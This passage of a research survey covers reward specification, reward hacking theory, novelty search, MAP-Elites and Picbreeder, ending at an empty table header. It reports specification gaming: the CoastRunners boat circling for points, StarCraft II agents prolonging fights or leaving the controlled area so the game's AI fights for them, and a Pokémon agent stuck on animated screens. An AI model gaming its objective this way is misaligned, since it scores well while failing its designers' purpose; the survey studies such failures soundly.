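One of their examples needs only two states and two actions. A robot passes through two rooms whatever it does, and in each it presses a red or a blue button. Alice wants it to press a different colour in each room, in either order. For "red, then blue" to beat "red, then red", blue must earn more than red in the second room. But then "blue, then blue" also beats "blue, then red", which is the opposite of what she wants. The same problem arises when a robot on a grid should keep moving in one direction, but any direction will do.

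To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many tiny environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every case, some of the sets had no fixed reward that made exactly those policies the best. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The tasks people want done are usually not random sets of policies, so these shares don't show how often a real designer would run into the problem.

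Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It compares the acceptable policies with policies that differ from them by a single action, and searches for a reward that scores the acceptable ones higher. However, Alice has to know the environment. They prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one reward that works in all of them. This is a problem for exploration, because designers often want a robot to explore an environment because they don't know it.

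### The conditions under which a fixed reward is enough

Bowling and colleagues worked out what has to be true of a goal for a fixed reward to express it. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does, in order. The preferences also cover gambles, such as a coin toss between two histories. A fixed reward can reproduce these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

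- Completeness: given any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z.
- Continuity: if she ranks X above Y and Y above Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
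- Temporal indifference: putting the same first step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

The first four are the classical conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern for a rational chooser. They guarantee that a number $u$ measures how good each history is, and that the designer ranks gambles by their average $u$. With temporal indifference as well, the value of a history that starts with step $t$ and continues as $h$ splits into two parts:

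$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Here $r(t)$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma(t)$ is the factor in the fifth condition, which acts as a discount. The two-button task violates that condition. Pressing red first makes blue the better second choice, and pressing blue first makes red better, but a factor from 0 to 1 can shrink a preference and cannot reverse it.

The limits on a robot's behaviour can violate an earlier condition, independence. Suppose the laboratory accepts at most a 1% chance of losing the mixing bench. A cautious plan yields 5 units of knowledge at no risk, and a bold plan yields 10 units at a 2% risk, so the laboratory must choose the cautious one. If the robot instead tosses a coin and carries out the plan only on heads, staying idle on tails, the bold plan yields 5 units on average at a 1% risk, which the laboratory accepts, while the cautious plan yields only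 2.5. The preference has reversed even though the idle option is the same for both plans, which independence rules out. Bowling and colleagues give a similar abstract example and cite a proof by Szepesvári that an ordinary reward generally cannot replace such limits. A flat ban is easier to handle because the designer can remove the action from the list.

Completeness may be the hardest condition to meet in research. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a person who might be unable to compare justice and mercy, which is different from valuing them equally. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can only encode goals in which everything can be compared on a common measure. A laboratory that wants "useful knowledge" would have to rank a better battery against a new theorem, and also rank discoveries nobody has imagined yet.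 A single number cannot represent the absence of a ranking, so other loss functions have the same problem.

### Rewards that remember and rewards that change

A designer can often fix the other failures by adding memory to the reward. At the hub, the reward only needs to record the last station the robot visited and give 1 point whenever the robot goes to the other one. The robot can visit either station first, but after that the only optimal policy is to alternate. Recording which button the robot pressed first solves the two-button task in the same way.

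In principle this works for any goal that meets the four classical conditions. The reward for each step is simply the amount by which it improves the history so far:

$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h).$$

Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward. Even at the hub, where each trip can go two ways, there are over a million possible histories after 20 trips. An agent could not realistically learn from a reward that treated each history separately. At the hub, a record of the last station is enough, but finding such a short summary is part of the designer's work.

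The other solution is to let the reward change during learning, as the maximum-entropy algorithm does. Zahavy and colleagues describe this as a game in which one player sets the rewards based on all visits so far, and the other finds the best policy for those rewards.

At the hub, the robot might always go to B in the first round of the game. The reward for C then rises, so the robot always goes to C in the second round, and its visits are then evenly split. The rewards are equal in the third round, so the robot can choose either station. If it chooses B, the reward for C is higher in the fourth. The imbalance is never more than one round's worth of visits, so it shrinks as a share of all visits as the rounds add up. Each round is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so existing algorithms can solve it. Zahavy and colleagues show that the same method also works for imitating an expert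 and for keeping average cost within limits.

Maximising the entropy of average visits can still surprise a designer, because it does not guarantee balance within each run. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* returns a collection of policies, and the agent picks one at random at the start of each run and follows it throughout. From the hub, the agent would then go only to B in half the runs and only to C in the other half. The average visits have the full 1.5 bits of entropy, but no single run is balanced. The paper also shows how to convert the collection into one policy with the same average visits, which here means tossing a coin before every trip. Both versions get the same score, so a designer who wants balance within each run needs a different objective, such as one that penalises the difference between the numbers of visits to B and C.

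### When a proxy can mislead

In the cases so far, the designer could state which outcomes are better. Usually she can measure only some of what matters, so she writes a proxy. *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that go wrong when people turn intentions into formal objectives: they leave out relevant constraints, choose a measurable stand-in that fails to capture the goal, or ignore the conditions in which people will use the system. The result can be specification gaming, often called reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective while failing its purpose.

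Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy makes this impossible. In their definition, a proxy is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

A proxy is unhackable if no improvement in the proxy can make the true result worse. An example setting is a robot that cleans any combination of three rooms.

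| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Value in the proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone outscores the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen, which is worth more than both |

An incomplete proxy is therefore not always dangerous. In the first row, the designer forgot the kitchen. The robot may leave it dirty, but it never gains proxy reward by making the whole house worse. The last two rows have the same proxy and differ only in how much the kitchen is really worth, so nobody could tell them apart by inspecting the proxy.

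The safe cases depend on the robot having a short list of fixed plans. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the robot can also randomise in any way, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good. Suppose three experiments have true values of 0, 1 and 3, and the proxy scores them 0, 2 and 3, which puts them in the right order. Always running the middle experiment scores 2 on the proxy but is truly worth 1. Tossing a coin between the worst and the best scores 1.5 on the proxy and is truly worth 1.5, so the proxy ranks the less valuable policy higher.

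The problem remains even if we consider only policies that already score well on the proxy. But for a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that neither matches the true ranking exactly nor gives every policy the same score.

By this very demanding standard, a single reversal in how a proxy ranks two policies makes it hackable, even if the loss of true reward is tiny and training would never move between those policies. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this caution weakens their practical conclusion that rewards learned from people may serve better as aids to training than as specifications to maximise.

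*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a definition closer to practice. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving for a self-driving car, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields a lower true reward than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

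### What happens to the things left out

Neither definition explains why optimising a reasonable proxy would do harm. One reason is that the system has limited resources, and whatever it uses on the measured features is unavailable for the others. Suppose the laboratory has 10 units of effort to divide between finding novel results, $a$, and making sure they are reliable, $b$. The true value of the work is $\sqrt a+\sqrt b$, so each further unit of effort on either adds less than the one before. The exploration objective measures only novelty, $\sqrt a$.

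| Effort on novelty | Effort on reliability | Measured score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

An even split has the highest true value, 4.47. Optimising the measured score moves all the effort to novelty and leaves a true value of 3.16, about 29% lower. Moving the last unit of effort to novelty raises the score by 0.16 but lowers the true value by 0.84. If the laboratory started from the first row, the score and the true value would rise together until the even split, so the proxy would look good at first.

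Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a robot whose objective rewards only some of the features of the world that a person cares about. They prove that if the robot keeps raising its score as far as it can and the world settles into a stable state, every feature missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. The proof assumes that the person always prefers more of each feature, that resources are limited, and that every feature has a lowest possible level. If a missing feature were still above its minimum, the robot could take a little from it to raise a rewarded one and score higher.

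The theorem doesn't show that this always does serious harm. If the true value in the laboratory were $a+b$, it would stay at 10 however the robot divided the effort, so ignoring reliability would do no harm. Even with the square roots, reliability cannot fall below zero, so the true value never drops below 3.16 as long as the laboratory uses all its effort.

A second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited losses. A missing feature must be able to fall very far, and gains elsewhere must not be able to offset that fall indefinitely. Formally, for any level of value, the set of possible states at least that good must be closed and bounded. Damage to people or equipment might fit these conditions better than unreliable results do.

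Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward only the first two, which are easier to measure. In the calculation, overall value rises at first, levels off and then falls. Whichever two features the designers reward, users and owners end up worse off in total than at the start.

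As a remedy, the paper proposes that the person keep changing the objective as the world changes. In the laboratory, someone could stop the robot when effort on novelty reaches 5 and begin to reward reliability. Someone would have to check reliability from time to time, even if nobody can measure it continuously.

Whether this example counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. If the standard is comparison with the base policy, and the laboratory had previously divided its effort evenly, the drop in true value from 4.47 to 3.16 would count. But if it had previously put only 2 units into each and wasted the other 6, the true value would have started at 2.83, and the narrow objective would have improved it. By the stricter standard of Skalse and colleagues, the proxy is hackable in both cases, because moving effort from reliability to novelty can raise the score and lower the true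 value.

### Three badly stated objectives

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, drawing on the work of more than 100 researchers. In 16 of them, the researchers involved describe events that nobody had formally documented before. In several of the 26, the behaviour resulted from an objective that its designers had stated badly.

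The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that also gives points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers rewarded their agent with the game score, assuming that it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. Dharna and colleagues point out that the boat would probably not have circled forever without the lagoon. A designer therefore has to examine the reward together with the whole environment, parts of which are still unknown when a system is exploring.

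To guide a team of agents towards winning battles based on the game StarCraft II, Samvelyan and his colleagues rewarded the team for damaging enemy units and their shields. Some of those units have shields that recover over time, so the agents could get more reward by prolonging the fight. Instead of destroying these units when they could, the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again.

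Removing such extra rewards did not guarantee the intended behaviour either. In early experiments without them, the agents' rewards went up and training seemed to be working. When the researchers looked at the battles, they found that the agents had learned to leave the area where the training program controlled them. The game's own, fairly competent AI then took over and fought for them.

In the third case, Whidden wanted an agent to explore the game Pokémon Red, so he stored shrunken copies of the screens it had seen and gave it an exploration bonus for any screen that was not close to a stored one. The bonus quickly got the agent out of its first room, but the agent then stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water, flowers and walking characters kept producing screens that counted as new. This is the noisy-TV problem in an unmodified game. Whidden raised the difference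 required for a screen to count as new, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

Researchers tell such stories because they are surprising, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often objectives fail. Experiments provide some evidence. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Pan and others, who wrote proxy rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In some experiments of this kind, the true reward rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Pan and others constructed their proxies for the experiments, so five out of nine is not a rate for ordinary projects either.

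### What better objectives and checking can repair

Dharna and colleagues argue that the same search for unexpected solutions can speed up science if researchers give it well-scoped objectives, check the results rigorously and use their own scientific judgement. Researchers would treat a surprising output as a hypothesis to test by experiment. Dharna and colleagues also expect most reward functions to have loopholes, and they advise designers to distrust a new objective even after extensive testing.

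Checking works best when it measures something that the objective leaves out. Checking whether the boat had finished the race would have immediately exposed the CoastRunners agent's failure, however high its score. In the Pokémon case, Whidden could see the flowers on the screen and understand what was wrong. Dharna and colleagues expect such problems to become harder to diagnose as tasks grow more complex, because it will be less obvious which features of the environment attract a curious agent. Whidden's repair also depended on his judgement that moving flowers were not worth exploring, and in a laboratory that studied plants, the same threshold might have hidden a discovery.

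Checking the results also does not redirect the search that produced them. If the robot has spent all 10 units on novelty, a reliability test will reject its weak results, but it won't recover the effort that should have gone into making them reliable. To redirect that effort, someone has to change the objective during the search. A final check can't help with a deceptive objective, whose score falls or fails to rise along the path to the best solution, because the search may never produce that solution.

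## The argument that ambitious searches should have no objective

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem deceptive if a reasonable search that follows the objective won't solve it in a reasonable time. One of their examples is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when the wearer tries to pull their fingers out. To get free, the wearer has to push their fingers further in first. A score for how far the fingers had come out would reward pulling, which never works.

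By that definition, a search that follows a deceptive objective fails. The open question is how many worthwhile problems are deceptive. Lehman and Stanley think that more ambitious problems are more likely to be deceptive, and that a search can sometimes do better by ignoring its goal. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (Stanley and Lehman, 2015) extends the argument from computer programs to human achievement in general.

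### The argument in four steps

1. A distant achievement depends on intermediate steps, which Lehman and Stanley call stepping stones.
2. Those steps seldom resemble the achievement.
3. A search that scores candidates by how closely they resemble the achievement therefore throws the steps away.
4. A search that keeps whatever is new will keep some of the steps, so it can reach the achievement without aiming for it.

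The second step is the least obvious. A review of the book, *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, gives the example of someone trying to build a computer 1,000 years ago. That person probably wouldn't have started by researching vacuum tubes, although the first computers depended on them. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of our flatworm ancestors, which looked nothing like humans. Lehman and Stanley also point out that evolution, mathematics and technology as a whole have no single final target. They think a fixed target would either be deceptive and stall the search, or be reachable and end it.

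These examples all trace a success backwards. They leave out the undirected searches that led nowhere and the achievements that people reached by aiming for them, so they can't show which approach works more often. Researchers can test that in experiments by running both kinds of search on the same problem.

### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's experiments use evolutionary algorithms. Such an algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, makes slightly altered copies of the best and repeats. The score, called fitness, normally measures closeness to the goal. Novelty search replaces it with a measure of how different a candidate's behaviour is from what the search has already seen:

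1. Run each candidate and describe what it did with a few numbers, such as the coordinates where a robot stopped.
2. Find the $k$ most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier behaviours.
3. Score the candidate by its average distance from them.
4. Add the candidate to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
5. Make altered copies of the highest-scoring candidates and start again.

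If $x$ is the new behaviour and $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are its nearest neighbours, the score is

$$\rho(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

Suppose that $k$ is 3 and that earlier robots stopped at the points (0, 0), (6, 0), (6, 3) and (3, 4). A new robot stops at (6, 8). Its distances from those points are 10, 8, 5 and 5, so its score is the mean of the three smallest, (5 + 5 + 8)/3 = 6. A second new robot stops at (3, 3), where the three smallest distances are 1, 3 and about 4.24, for a score of about 2.75. With a threshold of 5, only the first new robot enters the archive.

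If the goal is at (3, 2), behind a wall, the second robot is 1 unit away from it and the first is about 6.7 units away. An objective that measured distance to the goal would score the second robot higher, even if the only way round the wall started near (6, 8). Novelty search scores the first robot higher. Once (6, 8) is in the archive, though, another robot that stops there has distances of 0, 5 and 5, and scores only 3.33.

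Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why such a search doesn't have to try everything. Many different control programs produce the same behaviour, so there are far fewer behaviours to find than programs. Their algorithm, NEAT, also starts with very small neural networks and gradually adds parts to them, so the search tends to find simple behaviours first. Once a two-legged robot has fallen over in several ways, it can only do something new by staying upright for longer.

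Novelty search never uses the experimenters' goal to choose between candidates, but the experimenters still have to check each candidate against that goal to know when to stop.

### The maze experiments

In the main experiment of *Abandoning Objectives*, a simulated robot had to cross a maze within a fixed time. It had six sensors for nearby walls and four that showed the rough direction of the goal. An evolved neural network controlled it. Both mazes had dead ends close to the goal. In the harder one, the robot had to move much further from the goal before reaching it.

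Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT with three scores: the novelty of the robot's final position, the closeness of that position to the goal, and a random number. They ran each version 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run. One evaluation is one robot's attempt at the maze.

| Score | Medium maze: runs solved | Average evaluations | Hard maze: runs solved | Average evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
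| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| Closeness to goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 | – |
| Random | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 | – |

On the hard maze, scoring networks by their closeness to the goal worked no better than giving them random scores. The same algorithm solved the maze almost every time when it scored them by novelty instead, so the objective caused the failure. On the medium maze, the objective worked, but more slowly than novelty, and the successful networks had nearly three times as many connections as those from novelty search.

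The walls helped novelty search, because a robot that kept hitting them could only reach new places by learning to steer. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, robots could score highly for novelty by wandering in slightly different directions across the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs and objective-based search in 2, which is not a significant difference.

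A person also has to choose the numbers that describe a behaviour, and this can matter as much as choosing an objective. Lehman and Stanley tested several descriptions on the enclosed hard maze. Recording 200 positions along each robot's route, which takes 400 numbers, did not significantly slow the search. Dividing the maze into 16 squares and recording only the final square made the search about three times slower. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, the search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. That description treats two robots on opposite sides of the goal as identical if they are equally far from it, so the search can miss a behaviour that would lead to a solution.

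The final position is a good description partly because the task is to reach a position, so a designer who chooses it is already using knowledge of the task to decide which differences count. Lehman and Stanley accept that the measure has to suit the problem and recommend novelty search where a sensible description is easy to find. They doubt that novelty search would work directly on classifying patterns, where neither walls nor physics limit what a program can do.

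Lehman and Stanley also tried a harder task, in which a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as possible. Over 50 runs, the best walkers covered 4.04 metres on average with novelty search and 2.88 metres with distance as the objective. The best single results were 13.7 and 6.8 metres, respectively. The comparison is less controlled than in the maze, because the novelty score used the robot's position at every second and the objective used only its start and end points. They argue that adding this timing information to the objective would have favoured a particular style of walking.

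To test whether novelty search's advantage grows with difficulty, Lehman and Stanley generated 360 random mazes and ran each method ten times on each maze, this time evolving short programs instead of neural networks. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than objective-based search and made better use of extra time. But every method got worse as the mazes got harder, and none reliably solved more than a few of the mazes with a shortest route over 80 steps.

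This result supports the third step of the argument better than the fourth. Following the objective became less useful as the problems became harder, but searching for novelty didn't make the hardest ones solvable. Lehman and Stanley accept this, and suggest that beyond some level of difficulty, perhaps no search that starts at random can reach a target chosen in advance. If so, a search could either reach modest targets or discover many interesting things nobody had asked for.

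### Adding a measure of quality

Novelty search does not reward improving a solution once it has found one. A robot that crosses the maze clumsily scores the same as one that crosses it smoothly if both stop in the same place. Lehman and Stanley suggest using novelty to find a rough solution and an objective to refine it, or rewarding both at once. They report that when Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009, novelty alone found solutions fastest, while novelty combined with the objective found more exact ones.

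Quality-diversity methods look for a large collection of different solutions that are each good of their kind. The best known is MAP-Elites, which *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced. The user chooses a few features and divides their possible values into a grid of cells. The algorithm, given as pseudocode in *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017), picks a random solution from the grid, alters it at random, and measures the new solution's features and quality. It puts the new solution in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a worse one.

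Suppose a laboratory designs walking robots, with height and weight as the features and speed as the quality. The first tall, heavy robot walks at 0.2 metres per second, and the fastest robot so far, which is short and light, walks at 2. An ordinary search for speed would discard the slow robot. MAP-Elites keeps it because its cell was empty. Altered copies of it may lead to a good design. If a new short, light robot walks at 1.5 metres per second, MAP-Elites discards it because its cell already holds the one that walks at 2.

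MAP-Elites therefore protects unpromising steps only if they differ in the features the user chose. Solutions within a cell still compete on the objective, so it can still be deceptive there. The method also needs a large number of evaluations, which Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) try to reduce in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* by assuming that the best solutions in different cells have much in common. But it gives the user a collection of alternatives. Researchers have used it, for example, to evolve controllers that let a robot adapt to damage.

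### Setting Picbreeder's discoveries as targets

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures. Visitors picked the images they liked from a set, and NEAT produced altered versions for the next round. They could publish their results for others to continue breeding. Stanley writes in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that over 1,000 users evolved almost 10,000 images in seven years. Some looked like cars, butterflies or faces, although their recent ancestors usually didn't.

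A small neural network generates each picture by turning each point's coordinates into its brightness or colour. One of the best-known pictures shows a skull. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users chose these pictures because they liked them, without a skull in mind.

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) turned six Picbreeder images into targets. They kept the same algorithm and kind of network, but replaced the human visitors with a score for how closely an image matched the target. They ran the search 20 times per target, for up to 30,000 generations each time.

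| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that matched it | Average generations to match | Connections on Picbreeder | Connections when matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | – | 57 | – |

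Picbreeder produced the Skull in 74 generations of 15 images, about 1,100 in all. An automated run could examine 4.5 million images without finding it. Even the successful runs built larger networks than the originals, because the score rewarded small changes that made part of an image look more like the target.

Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate measure of similarity would have made things worse, because the early ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye and would have scored even lower. They had also checked that their own measure worked when little remained to be found. When they supplied the right network structure for the Simple image and left only five connection weights to adjust, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

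Their reply is a good objection to any score that compares how images look. A score for another property, such as symmetry, might have kept the right ancestors, but its designer would have needed to know in advance that symmetry was a useful step.

However, the experiment both added a target and removed the people, who could recognise a promising shape and follow it. It didn't test an automatic novelty search on the same pictures, so the results don't show that novelty search would have found the Skull. Woolley and Stanley point out that human users also get frustrated when they try to breed a particular picture, which suggests that the target itself causes much of the difficulty. But this observation comes from experience with the site, not from a controlled comparison.

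The choice of targets also makes Picbreeder look better than it would in a fair comparison. Its users found the Skull once, and would probably not find it again if they started over. The researchers then tested whether the automated search could produce that exact image. Woolley and Stanley accept that Picbreeder shows no tendency to repeat the discovery, but they think we should judge such a system by whether it keeps producing interesting pictures, not by whether it finds the same ones again. That is reasonable for someone who wants interesting pictures, but it doesn't help someone who needs a particular one.

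### Identical pictures from different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) did reach the Skull by aiming for it. The study trained a network to produce exactly the same image as the Picbreeder network. It used stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts all the connection weights slightly to reduce the error. Gradient descent works on a network with a fixed structure, whereas NEAT also had to find the structure, so the two tasks were not equally hard. Still, the result shows that one search method can reach a target that another misses, so whether an objective is deceptive depends partly on how the search moves.

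Kumar and colleagues focused on the internal structure of the two networks. In the Picbreeder network, single parts often corresponded to whole features of the picture, and changing one weight could smoothly open the skull's mouth. In the trained network, similar changes mostly distorted the image. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in separate pieces, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs unrelated ones.

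An objective that compares only the finished pictures gives both networks the same score, even though one is much easier to build on. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large AI models may share the other network's fault, which would make them worse at generalising, at creative work and at learning new things. They did not test this on large models, and they call their paper a position paper about a toy problem. They do not claim that Picbreeder's method is better or that all gradient descent has this effect.

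*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) tested one of the predicted benefits. Lehman and Stanley built small networks by hand to compute the V-shaped function $y=|x|$, so that a single weight controlled the slope of both sides. Using only positive values of $x$, they repeatedly trained these networks to make the V steeper and then return it to its original slope. The hand-built networks preserved the shape of the untrained left side much better than networks that had learned the function from examples. Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage with images.

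The advantage depended on whether the new training was compatible with the network's organisation. Too large a change in slope could break it, as could asymmetrical data. Lehman and Stanley also passed some of the benefit on to new networks by adding a loss term that rewarded copying the well-organised ones. So an objective can produce good organisation when there is an example to copy, though in these experiments the examples came from hand design or from Picbreeder.

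### When an objective is enough

Objectives work well if each improvement in the score is a step towards the solution. If people know the intermediate steps, they can reward each one in turn, as evolutionary researchers have long done. Lehman and Stanley don't dispute this, but they argue that nobody knows the steps beforehand for ambitious problems. They also warn against concluding from their results that novelty search is better than searching for an objective.

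The Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero is harder to reconcile with the argument against objectives, because nobody listed its steps and its objective never changed. DeepMind's earlier program, AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, with winning as its objective. Dharna and colleagues, who include Lehman, quote David Silver, one of AlphaGo Zero's developers, on how the program rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over a very long time. It then replaced some of them with its own, which leading players now study. In Silver's account, the program keeps trying new strategies and keeps those that work, so that millions of small discoveries add up to large ones.

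A fixed objective can therefore lead to discoveries that surprise experts. But AlphaGo Zero, unlike the maze robot, had an opponent that improved along with it, so winning never became so hard that the search stalled or so easy that it ended. Lehman and Stanley discuss contests of this kind as a way around deception, but warn that they often settle into mediocre play or cycle through the same strategies. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, add that the rules of Go keep the search manageable. A laboratory has no equally easy and reliable test of whether a discovery is good.

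### Whether novelty is an objective

Novelty is an objective if the word means any quantity that a search tries to maximise, and its loss function is $-\rho(x)$. Lehman and Stanley answer that researchers in their field use "objective" to mean a description of where a search should end up. Novelty doesn't favour any fixed place, because each place's score depends on what the search has already found.

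The difference is real, as the falling score at (6, 8) shows, but it supports a narrower claim than the slogan about abandoning objectives. The search still maximises a formula, but it has no fixed target. The formula also depends on a behaviour description that a person wrote, and it can mislead like any other proxy.

In the maze, for example, a search for novelty could keep producing robots that stop a millimetre apart for ever. Lehman and Stanley admit that nobody would find these interesting, and leave the gap between new and interesting behaviour to later research. Hughes and colleagues try to close it by adding a second requirement. The things a system produces must keep surprising an observer, and studying the earlier ones must help the observer predict the later ones. The noisy television fails the first requirement once the observer has learned the odds. A television that keeps switching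 to unrelated channels fails the second, because studying the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

What counts as interesting then depends on the observer, who decides which features are worth predicting. On Picbreeder, visitors made that judgement each time they picked an image. Hughes and colleagues propose that large models trained on human writing and images could make it instead, because these models have learned much about what people find interesting.

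## Systems that write their own objectives

A designer can let a system choose its own goals or write its own reward functions. The system still needs a rule for choosing them, which is its meta-objective. This rule can be a formula, a test that determines which reward functions to keep, or an instruction to a language model to propose the next goal based on the latest results.

### From self-chosen goals to written rewards

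The simplest approach fixes the form of the reward and leaves the target open. If the agent picks a state $g$ as its goal, its reward is

$$R_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s=g,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The agent changes its own reward function whenever it picks a new $g$. Jin and colleagues' reward-free algorithm also made up rewards of this kind, but it worked through every state in turn. When there are too many possible goals to try them all, the agent has to choose which ones to practise.

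*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) reviews the earlier answers. In 2007, Oudeyer and colleagues built an agent that sought learning progress, meaning improvement in its predictions. Oudeyer, Colas and others later applied this idea to goals, so that the agent practises whichever goals it is getting better at achieving. If the laboratory robot had raised its success rate at setting the learnable machine from 40% to 60%, while its success rate at the predictable machine had stayed at 95%, it would keep practising with the learnable machine. The designers of such agents still decide what can be a goal and what counts as success.

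Language models made it possible to write a reward as a program, so a goal no longer had to be a state on a list. In Eureka, which Ma and colleagues published in 2024, a person names the task and a language model writes the code for a reward. An agent trains on that reward, and the model uses the training results to improve the code. OMNI, from 2023, instead uses a language model to help choose the task. The model judges which tasks people would find interesting, and the agent practises the ones it can also learn.

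Other researchers have trained systems to learn their own loss functions. Gershman points out that they usually tied the learned loss to an outside measure of task performance. Without one, the system could adopt a loss that gives every output a perfect score. An agent that chooses its own goals without such a measure needs some other protection against this.

### Rewarding better-than-expected results

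Gershman's proposal is to choose goals that will turn out better than the agent expects. For each goal $g$, the agent keeps an estimate $\hat V_g(s)$ of the total reward it will collect from state $s$. The true value, $V_g(s)$, is what its present policy would really collect on average. After each step, the agent computes a prediction error:

$$\delta_t=R_g(s_t)+\gamma\,\hat V_g(s_{t+1})-\hat V_g(s_t).$$

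Here $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor for later rewards. The error is positive when a step goes better than the agent expected. The quantity to maximise, called expected prediction error, is the average of the discounted sum of these errors.

This sum has a simple form. Over $T$ steps,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\delta_t=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t R_g(s_t)+\gamma^T\hat V_g(s_T)-\hat V_g(s_0).$$

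Every estimate except the first and the last cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign, as the estimate for the next state, and once with a minus sign, as the estimate for the current one. If the estimates cannot grow without limit, the term with $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. The average of the remaining rewards is the true value, so

$$U_g(s_0)=V_g(s_0)-\hat V_g(s_0).$$

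Expected prediction error is therefore the true value minus the estimated value. The cancellation requires the estimates to stay fixed, or nearly fixed, while the agent adds up the errors.

Suppose a run ends when the robot reaches its goal and discounting is negligible. The value of a goal is then the probability of reaching it. If the robot predicts a 30% chance of success but succeeds 80% of the time, the errors add up to $1-0.3=0.7$ in a successful run and $-0.3$ in a failed one. The average is $0.8\times0.7-0.2\times0.3=0.5$, which equals the actual success rate minus the predicted one, $0.8-0.3$.

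| Goal for the laboratory robot | True value | Estimated value | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
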